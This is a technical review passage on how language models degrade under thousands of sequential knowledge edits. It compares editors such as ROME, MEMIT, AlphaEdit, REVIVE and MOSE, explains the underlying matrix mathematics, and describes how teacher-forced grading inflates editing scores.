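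The quality of the generated text also declines. Given the start of a sentence about the language spoken in Kentucky, the edited GPT-J wrote "Finnish" over and over.

| Editor | Where the sudden break came | Before the break |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample | New edits succeed, older ones slowly fade |
| MEMIT | After about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and 4,000 on GPT-2 XL | Some new edits fail, but the model forgets about a third as many as with ROME |
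| MEND | All earlier edits lost before 100 edits | No lasting success |
| Constrained fine-tuning | None observed | New edits succeed, but only a handful of older ones remain at any time |

In most of the ROME runs, a single test after edit 1,000 would have shown that the model was ruined, but not whether the damage built up evenly or came at once, or which edit caused it. It would also have missed the slow phase, when new edits still work but the model is already losing old ones. Average immediate efficacy is also misleading, because it would make constrained fine-tuning look nearly perfect.

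The breaking point for ROME varied about tenfold between random samples from the same dataset, so one run gives a poor estimate of how many edits an editor can make safely. A model can also start failing at different general tasks at different times. With MEMIT, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before the sudden break.

### One edit that ruins a model

Gupta and colleagues then took each fact at which ROME had broken the model and edited it first in a fresh copy. These edits, which they call disabling edits, broke the copy too. A disabling edit made alone moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. With MEMIT, the fact at which a sequence of edits had broken the model did not break the model when it was edited first.

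Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for such edits systematically. They edited a fresh copy of the model for each record and flagged every copy whose perplexity exceeded 1,000. ROME caused collapse on CounterFact in all three models they tested, with 77 records for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B. These are the models with the highest perplexity after one edit, with accuracy in per cent:

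| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before | 68 | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, after | 179,838 | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, before | 50 | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-J, after | 184,391 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 37 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, after | 7,751 | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

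In PIQA, a model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible of four continuations, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. After the edit, each model scored close to chance on all three.

For the two GPT models, the subject of a harmful record is mostly a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in an edit that changes the creator of Minecraft to IBM. For Llama-2, the subject usually ends in a full stop, like "Joe Garagiola Sr." The Eiffel Tower fits neither pattern, because its name is more than one word and doesn't end in a full stop.

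These counts may explain much of the variation in how many edits ROME can make before the model breaks. If Yang and colleagues tested all 21,919 records, about one in 285 is harmful for GPT-2 XL and one in 258 for GPT-J. In a random sequence, the first harmful record would come after roughly 260 to 285 edits on average, and only 2% to 3% of sequences would get through 1,000 edits without one. That fits the range of 100 to 1,000 edits well. However, nobody has shown that the two studies found the same facts, and a model weakened by earlier edits could break on a less harmful edit.

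The average scores of earlier studies could easily hide this. One failure in 258 edits lowers an average by less than half a percentage point, and a harmful edit can still pass its own tests.

### Perplexity as a cheap warning

Running a full set of downstream tasks after every edit takes too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity instead. In their main search, they used only 50 sentences per edited model, drawn from books, Wikipedia and web pages. To check whether perplexity reflects task performance, they produced 23 versions of each of the three models, with perplexities from normal to around 50,000, and ran the tasks on all of them. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored worse.

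A locality test can miss damage that perplexity detects. One edit to GPT-2 XL passed its locality test perfectly, yet perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%. Another edit failed its locality test completely, but perplexity stayed at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 70.8%, the same as in the unedited model. The locality score for a single edit is based on very few questions, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

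They also made 107 edits in a row to each model, once with the harmful records they had found and once with ordinary ones. For Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Editor | Perplexity, ordinary edits | Perplexity, harmful edits | PIQA, ordinary edits | PIQA, harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37 | 37 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
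| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion | 78.0 | 54.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 | 70.7 | 52.6 |

Across the three models, nearly every editor caused collapse within 60 harmful edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, largely because only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded.

The MEMIT row also shows that the warning threshold of 1,000 detects collapse but misses serious damage before that. Llama-2's perplexity was only 99.8 when its exact-match score on Natural Questions had already fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. Comparing perplexity with the model's starting value would have given a warning sooner, because perplexity had more than doubled.

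### Losses on general tasks

Gu and colleagues looked more broadly at what edited models can still do. They used zsRE edits on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, and tested eight abilities without giving the models any worked examples:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | RTE |
| Answering questions from memory | Natural Questions |
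| Answering yes-or-no questions | BoolQ |
| Choosing the next line of a dialogue | MuTual |
| Summarizing conversations | SAMSum |
| Finding names in a text | CoNLL03 |
| Judging sentiment | SST2 |

Knowledge Neurons did the most harm. A single edit, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tests. Guessing between the two sentiment labels would score about 50%, so a score near zero probably means the model had stopped writing either one. With ROME, the scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated.

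Editing many facts in one batch avoids the problem of later updates overwriting earlier ones, but it can still harm the model. With MEND and MEMIT, a single update usually damaged the model's general abilities more when it contained more facts.

Gu and colleagues also measured how far ROME moved the weights of GPT-2 XL. For each weight W and its change ΔW, they calculated the relative change δ = |ΔW / W|:

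| Edits | Sum of absolute changes | Weights with δ above 7.7% | Weights with δ above 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

After 15 edits, more than half of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by over 17%. The total change grew about sevenfold, more slowly than the number of edits, which suggests that some of the changes cancelled out.

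The downward drift with ROME seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that 107 ordinary ROME edits left Llama-2 almost unharmed. Differences between the tests may partly explain this. In PIQA and HellaSwag, the model's answer is whichever given option it assigns the highest probability, whereas many of the eight tasks require it to write an answer in the right form. A slightly damaged model could lose the ability to write such answers before it loses the ability to choose between options. The two studies also took their edits from different datasets.

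### Longer runs since 2024

The breaking points from 2024 apply to the editors of that time. By 2026, runs of 10,000 edits or more were common, and several groups tracked general abilities throughout:

| Study | Length of run | Older editors | Newer editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* | 10,000 edits, in batches of 100 | ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning degrade; AlphaEdit drops later | RLSEdit holds up better |
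| *HiEdit* | 20,000 zsRE edits | Most tasks drop sharply after 5,000 | HiEdit stays strong |
| *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* | 20,877 CounterFact edits | Near zero on GLUE-style tasks, typically by 4,000 | NAS lasts the whole run |
| *More Edits, More Stable* | Up to 30,000 edits | Rapid decline | StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit largely stable |

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) covers older editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and its own editor, NAS. NAS kept most task scores steady, but its score for recognizing paraphrases fell noticeably. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after 10,000 edits Llama 3 was still comparable to the unedited model on most tasks, including MMLU. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) follows five GLUE tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the longest of the four runs.

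Each of these papers introduces one of the editors that did well, so independent repetitions would be stronger evidence. Stable GLUE scores also don't show that the edits survived. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) checks this by retesting the earliest edits, up to the first 4,000, after all 10,000 are in place. It also tests mathematics and programming, which are harder than most GLUE tasks.

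The edit counts aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because 10,000 edits in batches of 100 take 100 updates, while Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 updates for 1,000 edits.

### Streams of real updates

CounterFact's edits are false statements in no particular order, whereas real corrections arrive over time. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a test called WikiBigEdit from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time steps, about 23 times as many records as CounterFact. *UltraEdit* (2025) uses WikiBigEdit and another large collection, UltraEditBench, and leaves out CounterFact and MQuAKE as too small for editing tests at this scale.

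A program builds WikiBigEdit by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata and collecting the facts that were added or changed. It drops ambiguous facts, such as those with several objects for the same subject and relation, and a language model turns the rest into questions. Other questions reword these, sometimes in the voice of a pirate or a detective, or ask about similar facts that the edits should not change. About 4% of the changes can be linked into two-step questions. The program can repeat the process with each new snapshot, so the benchmark can keep growing.

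Some changes in Wikidata only add old facts that were missing, so the benchmark mixes recent news with obscure older facts, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 failed on 82% of the questions before any update.

Weight editors failed within the first 2% of this stream of half a million questions. On Llama-2-7B, ROME, its revised version R-ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model.

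Thede and colleagues compared them with two general methods. The first, LoRA fine-tuning on each time step, worked well for about 100,000 updates, but performance then fell to the starting level or below. Mixing the newly trained LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each step slowed learning at first, but the model forgot little and kept learning new facts throughout the stream.

The second was retrieval, which stores the updates outside the model and puts the two closest matches into the prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions because the search can find the identical question in memory. It scored 79% on rewordings and 66% on questions in an assumed voice. Accuracy on older facts declined as the memory filled up, and two-step questions barely improved because the search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Answering also took up to twice as long.

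Which method looks best can depend on when the model is tested. Choi applied a 24-month stream of 4,739 Wikidata changes to Llama-3.2-1B. One method retrained the model on all past facts every month, using a small LoRA. The other did so only every six months and made small updates in between, so its accuracy peaked at months 6, 12, 18 and 24. Monthly retraining was 4.9 percentage points more accurate at month 23 but 13.1 points less accurate at month 24, just after the other method's full retraining. When monthly retraining used a larger LoRA, the two methods tied in the final test, although monthly retraining was 9.3 points more accurate on average over the two years.

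## Why repeated edits damage a model, and how far newer editors prevent it

Editors such as ROME and MEMIT add a matrix of changes to a layer's weights with every update. After t updates, the layer's matrix is

W_t = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_t

Every change stays in this sum. The change that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is still there 1,000 edits later, along with the side effects of every edit since.

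### How the changes add up

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two updates,

‖Δ₁ + Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + 2⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩

where the last term multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is zero if the updates are at right angles and large if they point the same way. If 10,000 updates of size 1 are all at right angles, their sum has size 100, but if they all point the same way, it has size 10,000.

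The changes also overlap with earlier edits. If ROME edits the tower first, the layer's later output for the tower's key k₁ is

W_t k₁ = v₁ + Δ₂k₁ + … + Δ_t k₁

Here v₁ is the value that makes the model output "Rome". Every other term should be zero, but a later edit with a similar key usually contributes a nonzero term. General abilities suffer in the same way, because the edited layer processes every token. An update that changes the layer's output for directions common in ordinary text affects summaries and arithmetic as well as facts.

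Damage from earlier edits can also make later edits more damaging. If an editor finds each new key and value by running the already edited model, distorted internal states can widen the gap between the current value and the wanted one, which makes the next update larger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that keys and gaps can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse. This could help explain why a model declines slowly and then collapses suddenly.

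### Two edits with overlapping keys

Suppose a layer outputs a single number, where positive values favour "Rome" and negative ones favour "Paris". One edit moves the tower to Rome and should shift its output by +1. The next moves the Colosseum to Paris and should shift its output by −1. The invented keys have two entries each: (1, 0) for the tower, (0.6, 0.8) for the Colosseum and (0, 1) for the Trevi Fountain, which should stay in Rome. If C in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, the first update is

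Δ₁ = 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0)

The two edited keys overlap by 0.6, so this also pushes the Colosseum 0.6 towards Rome. The second edit therefore has to shift the Colosseum's output by −1.6:

Δ₂ = −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28)

| | Tower | Colosseum | Trevi Fountain | Size of total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| After both edits in sequence | 0.04 | −1 | −1.28 | 1.28 |
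| Both edits fitted together | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2.24 |

The second edit works but almost erases the first. Fitting the two edits together keeps both, but it requires a larger change and pushes the fountain towards Paris twice as hard as the Colosseum. If the two edited keys overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, the joint change would have a size of about 14. Overlapping keys lead to forgetting, larger weights or both.

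### A fault in ROME's code

Some of the early collapses had a simpler cause. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, investigated the single edits that ruin a fresh model and found that the released code didn't match ROME's published formula. The formula uses one key k throughout, averaged over random prefixes. The code mixed it with k°, the key of the prompt without a prefix:

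Δ = (v − Wk°) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

In the correct formula, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive. In the mixed version, the denominator can come close to zero if the two keys point in very different directions, which makes the update enormous. For example, if C is the identity, k is (1, 0) and k° is (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01 instead of 1. The edited matrix still maps k° to exactly v, so an edit that ruins the model can pass the efficacy test.

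This would fit what Yang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where most harmful edits had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. Such a subject is the first token the model reads unless a prefix comes before it, so its keys with and without a prefix may differ far more than they do for most subjects.

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses k everywhere, and a second version, p-ROME, uses k° everywhere. Gupta and colleagues tested them on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact records, first resetting the model after each edit and then making all the edits in a row. The last column gives the old answer's average lead over the new one on neighbourhood prompts, in percentage points.

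| Editor | Protocol | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighbours | Lead on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original code | Reset | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 10.25 |
| r-ROME | Reset | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 26.0 |
| ROME, original code | In a row | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | −0.05 |
| r-ROME | In a row | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 0.16 |
| p-ROME | In a row | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | −1.54 |

With r-ROME, the updates were orders of magnitude smaller and the sudden collapse disappeared, but the gradual damage remained. After 5,000 edits, the old answer's lead over the new one on neighbours had shrunk from 26 points to almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues also report that the updates kept growing and that performance on general tasks still declined after many edits, which they consider an inherent limitation of ROME.

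Two earlier results also suggest that the code was only part of the problem. In the WikiBigEdit test, r-ROME still collapsed early. MEMIT broke a model at certain facts, but editing those facts in a fresh copy didn't break it, so the accumulation of edits is the likelier cause there.

### The strongest directions in the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the parts of a weight matrix that general abilities depend on. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

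W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

An input along the direction bᵢ comes out along aᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The bᵢ are at right angles to each other, as are the aᵢ, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

Researchers first rebuilt the matrices of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) from only their strongest components, whose singular values make up 5% of the total. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. This figure overstates how much ability the model kept, because guessing on a two-way task scores about 50%, which is already 62.5% of an original score of 80%.

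They then added random noise of the same total size to different groups of directions. Noise in the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest had little effect. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because each group makes up a tenth of the sum of singular values, so the strongest group contains the fewest directions and each of those directions receives more noise.

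To see what editing does to these directions, Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. After each round t, they rebuilt the matrix from its strongest parts (10% of the sum this time) and compared the result Ŵ_t with the original Ŵ₀:

LS_t = ⟨Ŵ_t, Ŵ₀⟩ / (‖Ŵ_t‖ · ‖Ŵ₀‖)

The score is 1 if the two have the same structure and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers also measured how far individual strong directions had rotated.

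Editing and GLUE scores fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The strong directions rotated gradually and ended up nearly at right angles to their original positions. LS_t fell sharply only after about round 15, so its drop would have been a late warning and can't have started the decline.

Their measurements of GPT-J's weights suggest how editing could displace the original structure so completely. The norm of one layer's weights rose from 105.5 to 5,590 after 2,000 MEMIT edits, and to 20,947 after 10,000. The original norm was less than 2% of the norm after 2,000 edits, so the edited matrix's strongest directions probably came mostly from the edits.

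### Projecting updates away from stored knowledge

*AlphaEdit* tries to confine edits to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. It starts from K₀, a sample of stored keys like the one ROME uses, and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the keys use that direction. The editor keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, collects them as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection

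P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying an update by P removes everything outside the kept directions. If the sampled keys didn't use those directions at all, the edit would leave the layer's output for them exactly as it was:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The full update also protects the keys of earlier edits, K_p:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the gaps between the wanted and current values. The identity matrix I limits the size of the update.

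Protecting keys limits which edits are possible, as the Colosseum example shows. If P protects the Trevi Fountain's key (0, 1), only the first entry of the weights can change. Moving the tower to Rome requires changing that entry by +1, and moving the Colosseum to Paris requires changing it by −1.67, so the two edits can't both succeed. A real layer has many more directions available, since keys in Llama 3 have 14,336 entries, but each protected direction leaves fewer for edits.

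These are the CounterFact scores after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
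| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

On zsRE with Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 94.5 for efficacy, 91.1 for rewordings and 32.6 for locality. The edited model also kept its original level of performance on six general tasks, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits. With the other editors tested, scores on those tasks were approaching zero after 2,000 edits.

The neighbourhood score on Llama 3 still fell by almost 22 points, although the method is supposed to leave stored knowledge unchanged. The equation holds only for the sampled keys, and only approximately, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. A key like the Louvre's can have a component in directions where the projection still allows changes.

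AlphaEdit's projection stopped protecting the model in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3's general abilities collapsed completely after 8,000 edits in batches of 100. When Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, AlphaEdit was already failing after about 2,000 edits.

### Keeping updates orthogonal to the strongest directions

REVIVE, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, protects the strongest directions of the matrix itself and doesn't need a sample of facts. It takes an update from any weight editor and writes it in terms of the original matrix's directions:

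Δ = Σ αᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼᵀ

Each αᵢⱼ measures how much the update sends inputs along bⱼ to outputs along aᵢ. REVIVE finds the smallest number m of leading directions whose singular values make up a chosen share τ of the total. It then sets αᵢⱼ to zero wherever i ≤ m or j ≤ m. The remaining update is at right angles to the protected directions on both the input and output sides, so inputs along b₁ to b_m produce the same output as before.

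Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 edits from each dataset to Llama 3, in batches of 100:

| Editor | CounterFact: rewordings | CounterFact: neighbours | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: rewordings | zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 31.8 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 32.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 30.5 |
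| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 | 89.3 | 31.7 |

With REVIVE, MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact rose from 62.3 to 95.6. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86.3% of their original performance on GLUE tasks. In GPT-J, the edited layer's norm reached only 163 after 10,000 MEMIT edits with the REVIVE filter, compared with 20,947 without it. These results are better evidence than the timing of the collapse that the strong directions matter, because the filter changed which directions an update could reach and the outcome changed as well. But the filter also makes updates smaller, which could account for part of the benefit.

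The neighbourhood scores were still nearly 30 points below the unedited model's. For NSE, an editor that changes selected neurons, REVIVE lowered the neighbourhood score from 86.1 to 65.7 while raising efficacy from 77.6 to 98.9. Without REVIVE, NSE had apparently preserved many neighbours because some of its edits had failed.

Gains from filtering updates may not carry over to edits made one at a time. Liu and colleagues applied four other filters to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits. One of them, RECT, sets small entries of the update to zero. The filters delayed collapse, but the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits. The study didn't test REVIVE, which made its 10,000 edits in 100 updates.

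### Multiplying the weights by a rotation

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, avoid the growing sum altogether. Their editor, MOSE, multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning one for which RᵀR = I. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. To choose R, the editor minimizes

λ‖RW₀K₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖RW₀K_E − V_E‖²

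The term with λ keeps the outputs for stored keys K₀ in place, and the other moves the outputs for the edited keys K_E towards their new values V_E. Finding the best R is a known problem with a direct solution. The editor puts the current outputs in one matrix, A = [√λ W₀K₀, W₀K_E], and the wanted outputs in another, B = [√λ W₀K₀, V_E]. If the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

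The norm can't grow, however many edits follow:

‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, also stays the same. With ROME and MEMIT, both quantities rose substantially on Llama 3.

Xu and colleagues tested MOSE on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B. They report that it improved sequential editing performance by 12.08% over current methods and that the models retained 95.73% of their general abilities across four tasks. These averages don't separate the gains in efficacy, rewordings and locality.

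The stability of these two quantities is weak evidence that a model still works. Xu and colleagues multiplied the weights by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and neither quantity grew significantly, but a random rotation would scramble the layer's output for every fact. MOSE preserves the strengths σᵢ and input directions bᵢ of the singular value decomposition but rotates the output directions aᵢ, and Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the strongest output directions was harmful too. The model's abilities therefore depend on the term with λ, which limits how far R moves stored outputs.

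A rotation also restricts which edits are possible. If the layer's current output is (3, 4), which has length 5, MOSE can turn it into (5, 0) but not into (10, 0).

### Making single edits match a batch

MEMIT can fit thousands of facts in a single batch with far less damage than it causes when it makes the same edits one at a time. Liu and colleagues derived an update rule that gives the same weights either way. Let Δ_t now be the total change after t edits, r_t the gap between the wanted value and the original weights' output for key k_t, and A_t a matrix that collects the stored keys and all edited keys so far:

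A_t = K₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_tk_tᵀ

They compare three rules:

| Rule | New total change Δ_t |
|---|---|
| Ignore past edits | Δ_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + k_tk_tᵀ)⁻¹ |
| Protect past keys | Δ_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹ |
| Match the batch | Δ_{t−1} + (r_t − Δ_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀA_t⁻¹ |

The term Δ_{t−1}k_t is what earlier edits already contribute to the new key's output. Without subtracting this term, the editor would add the full gap even if earlier edits had partly closed it.

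In a one-dimensional example where every key is 1, K₀ is 1 and the gap is always r, the total change after 10,000 edits is 5,000r if the editor ignores past edits, about 8.8r if it protects past keys, and just under r if it matches the result of making all the edits in one batch. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the size of the weights that grow linearly with the number of edits for the first kind of editor, grow logarithmically for the second and stay constant for the third.

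The proofs of the logarithmic and constant ceilings assume that the edited keys eventually cover every direction. But 10,000 single edits to Llama 3 can't cover them all, because its keys have 14,336 entries. Without this assumption, similar reasoning gives the batch-matching rule a ceiling that rises with the square root of the number of edits. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence than the theorem.

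They made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B with a version of MEMIT that follows the batch-matching rule, and scored them by top-1 accuracy:

| Dataset and edits | Efficacy | Rewordings | Locality | Sentiment | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 |
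| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 82.5 | 70.5 |

The model lost almost no general ability, and most edits survived. The length of the run explains little of the low score on CounterFact rewordings, which was already 54.4 after 1,000 edits. The weights also kept growing, but at a slowing rate. The norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000.

The baseline for locality on Llama 3 is probably close to 21.6, the score of SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory and had an efficacy of 0 after 10,000 edits. A batch-matching version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 for locality, 92.5 for efficacy and 71.4 for rewordings. GRACE had perfect efficacy, but its edits carried over to only 13.8% of rewordings.

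The batch-matching MEMIT's advantage over other sequential editors depends on the dataset. After 6,000 single edits to Llama 3, it scored 96.4 for efficacy on CounterFact, compared with 64.6 for HSE, which also takes past edits into account. On zsRE, their scores were almost equal, at 97.7 for MEMIT and 97.8 for HSE.

The subtraction may not be the cause of the gain. *AlphaEdit* effectively does the same subtraction, because it defines its gaps relative to the current weights. The batch-matching editor also takes its keys and gaps from the original model each time, so damage to the edited model can't distort them, and this may matter as much.

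Rounding errors are a practical problem. The fastest implementation updates the inverse of A_t step by step, and its efficacy on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2. Recomputing the total change from the original weights gave 91.3, the same as making all the edits in one batch. The reported running time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other editors, is for the fastest implementation.

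The exact match also requires the editor to treat each layer independently. In standard MEMIT, a change to one layer alters the keys of the next. With standard MEMIT, computing the target values from the current model gave efficacy scores of 93.8 on CounterFact and 98.3 on zsRE. A true batch scored lower, at 92.1 and 91.3, so matching the batch is not the best possible result.

### What the long runs tested

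Liu and colleagues evaluated performance after 10,000 edits using the standard editing scores and general tasks. They list as an open problem that weight edits may change a model's answers without enabling it to reason from the new facts.

Like *AlphaEdit*, Zhang and colleagues also had the edited models write text. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, REVIVE raised MEMIT's consistency score from 4.4 to 29.4, above the unedited model's 24.2. This is good evidence that the model can still write about the right subjects, though the score only compares vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the newer evaluation methods that cast doubt on the standard scores.

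*AlphaEdit* includes tests of implied facts on MQuAKE. In an independent comparison by Yao and colleagues, the editor's changes lowered Llama 3's multi-hop accuracy. The editor scored higher for logical generalization in tests by Huang and colleagues, but many of the implied facts were supplied as additional edits.

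## How the way of asking and grading changes the score

An editing method's score depends partly on how testers ask the question and grade the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* compared the procedure common in editing papers with the way researchers normally test question answering. Average efficacy was about 96% with the first and between 39% and 56% with the second, depending on the dataset.

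### Questions the model had answered wrongly

The study introduced QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions. Of these, 11,313 came from TriviaQA, a collection from trivia websites; 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI; and 3,610 from Natural Questions. Each edit inserts the correct answer to a real question, unlike edits in CounterFact, which insert false statements. The researchers scored each model only on questions it got wrong before the edit, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model.

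In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new answer is Horacio Coppola. GPT-4 wrote one rewording of each question and marked its subject, which editing methods like ROME need to know. The locality questions are random ones from zsRE, so they have the usual weakness of random facts as a test of damage.

### Four choices in a test

The study breaks a test down into four choices:

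| Choice | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of the output | At the length of the correct answer | At a stopping point the model writes itself, such as a full stop or new line |
| Grading | Share of matching tokens | A second language model marks the answer right or wrong |

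Teacher forcing and cutting the output at the right length both require the correct answer in advance, which isn't available when someone asks a model a real question.

### One answer under both procedures

Another question in QAEdit is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose that each word is one token and that the edit worked badly, so that the model's first choice is still "Albert". The model's later choices in this example are also invented:

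| Token | Teacher forcing: text so far | Model's choice | Free generation: text so far | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Albert | the question | Albert |
| 2 | … Wilhelm | Conrad | … Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | … Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | … Albert Einstein | full stop |

With teacher forcing, the tester replaces the wrong first word with the right one, and the model completes the name. It scores two out of three. With free generation, the first error leads to the second, and the model scores zero. In symbols, if x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct answer, the model's choice for token i is

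teacher forcing: argmax_w P(w | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)
free generation: argmax_w P(w | x, ŵ₁ … ŵᵢ₋₁)

where ŵ₁ … ŵᵢ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already chosen. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, teacher forcing needs only one pass through the model for the whole answer, which makes it quick to run.

In the formulas, the two lines are identical if the model gets every token right with teacher forcing, so free generation produces the same answer. Teacher forcing therefore can't give a wrong answer a perfect score, but it raises the score by giving partial credit for the tokens after an error. This can happen more often in longer answers. When Park and Jo tested a diffusion model on answers of several tokens, the output contained part of the answer more often than all of it, and the gap widened as the answers got longer.

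Cutting the output short can also hide a model's failure to stop. In the study's example, an edited model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name. A tester who kept only the first three words would see only the correct answer.

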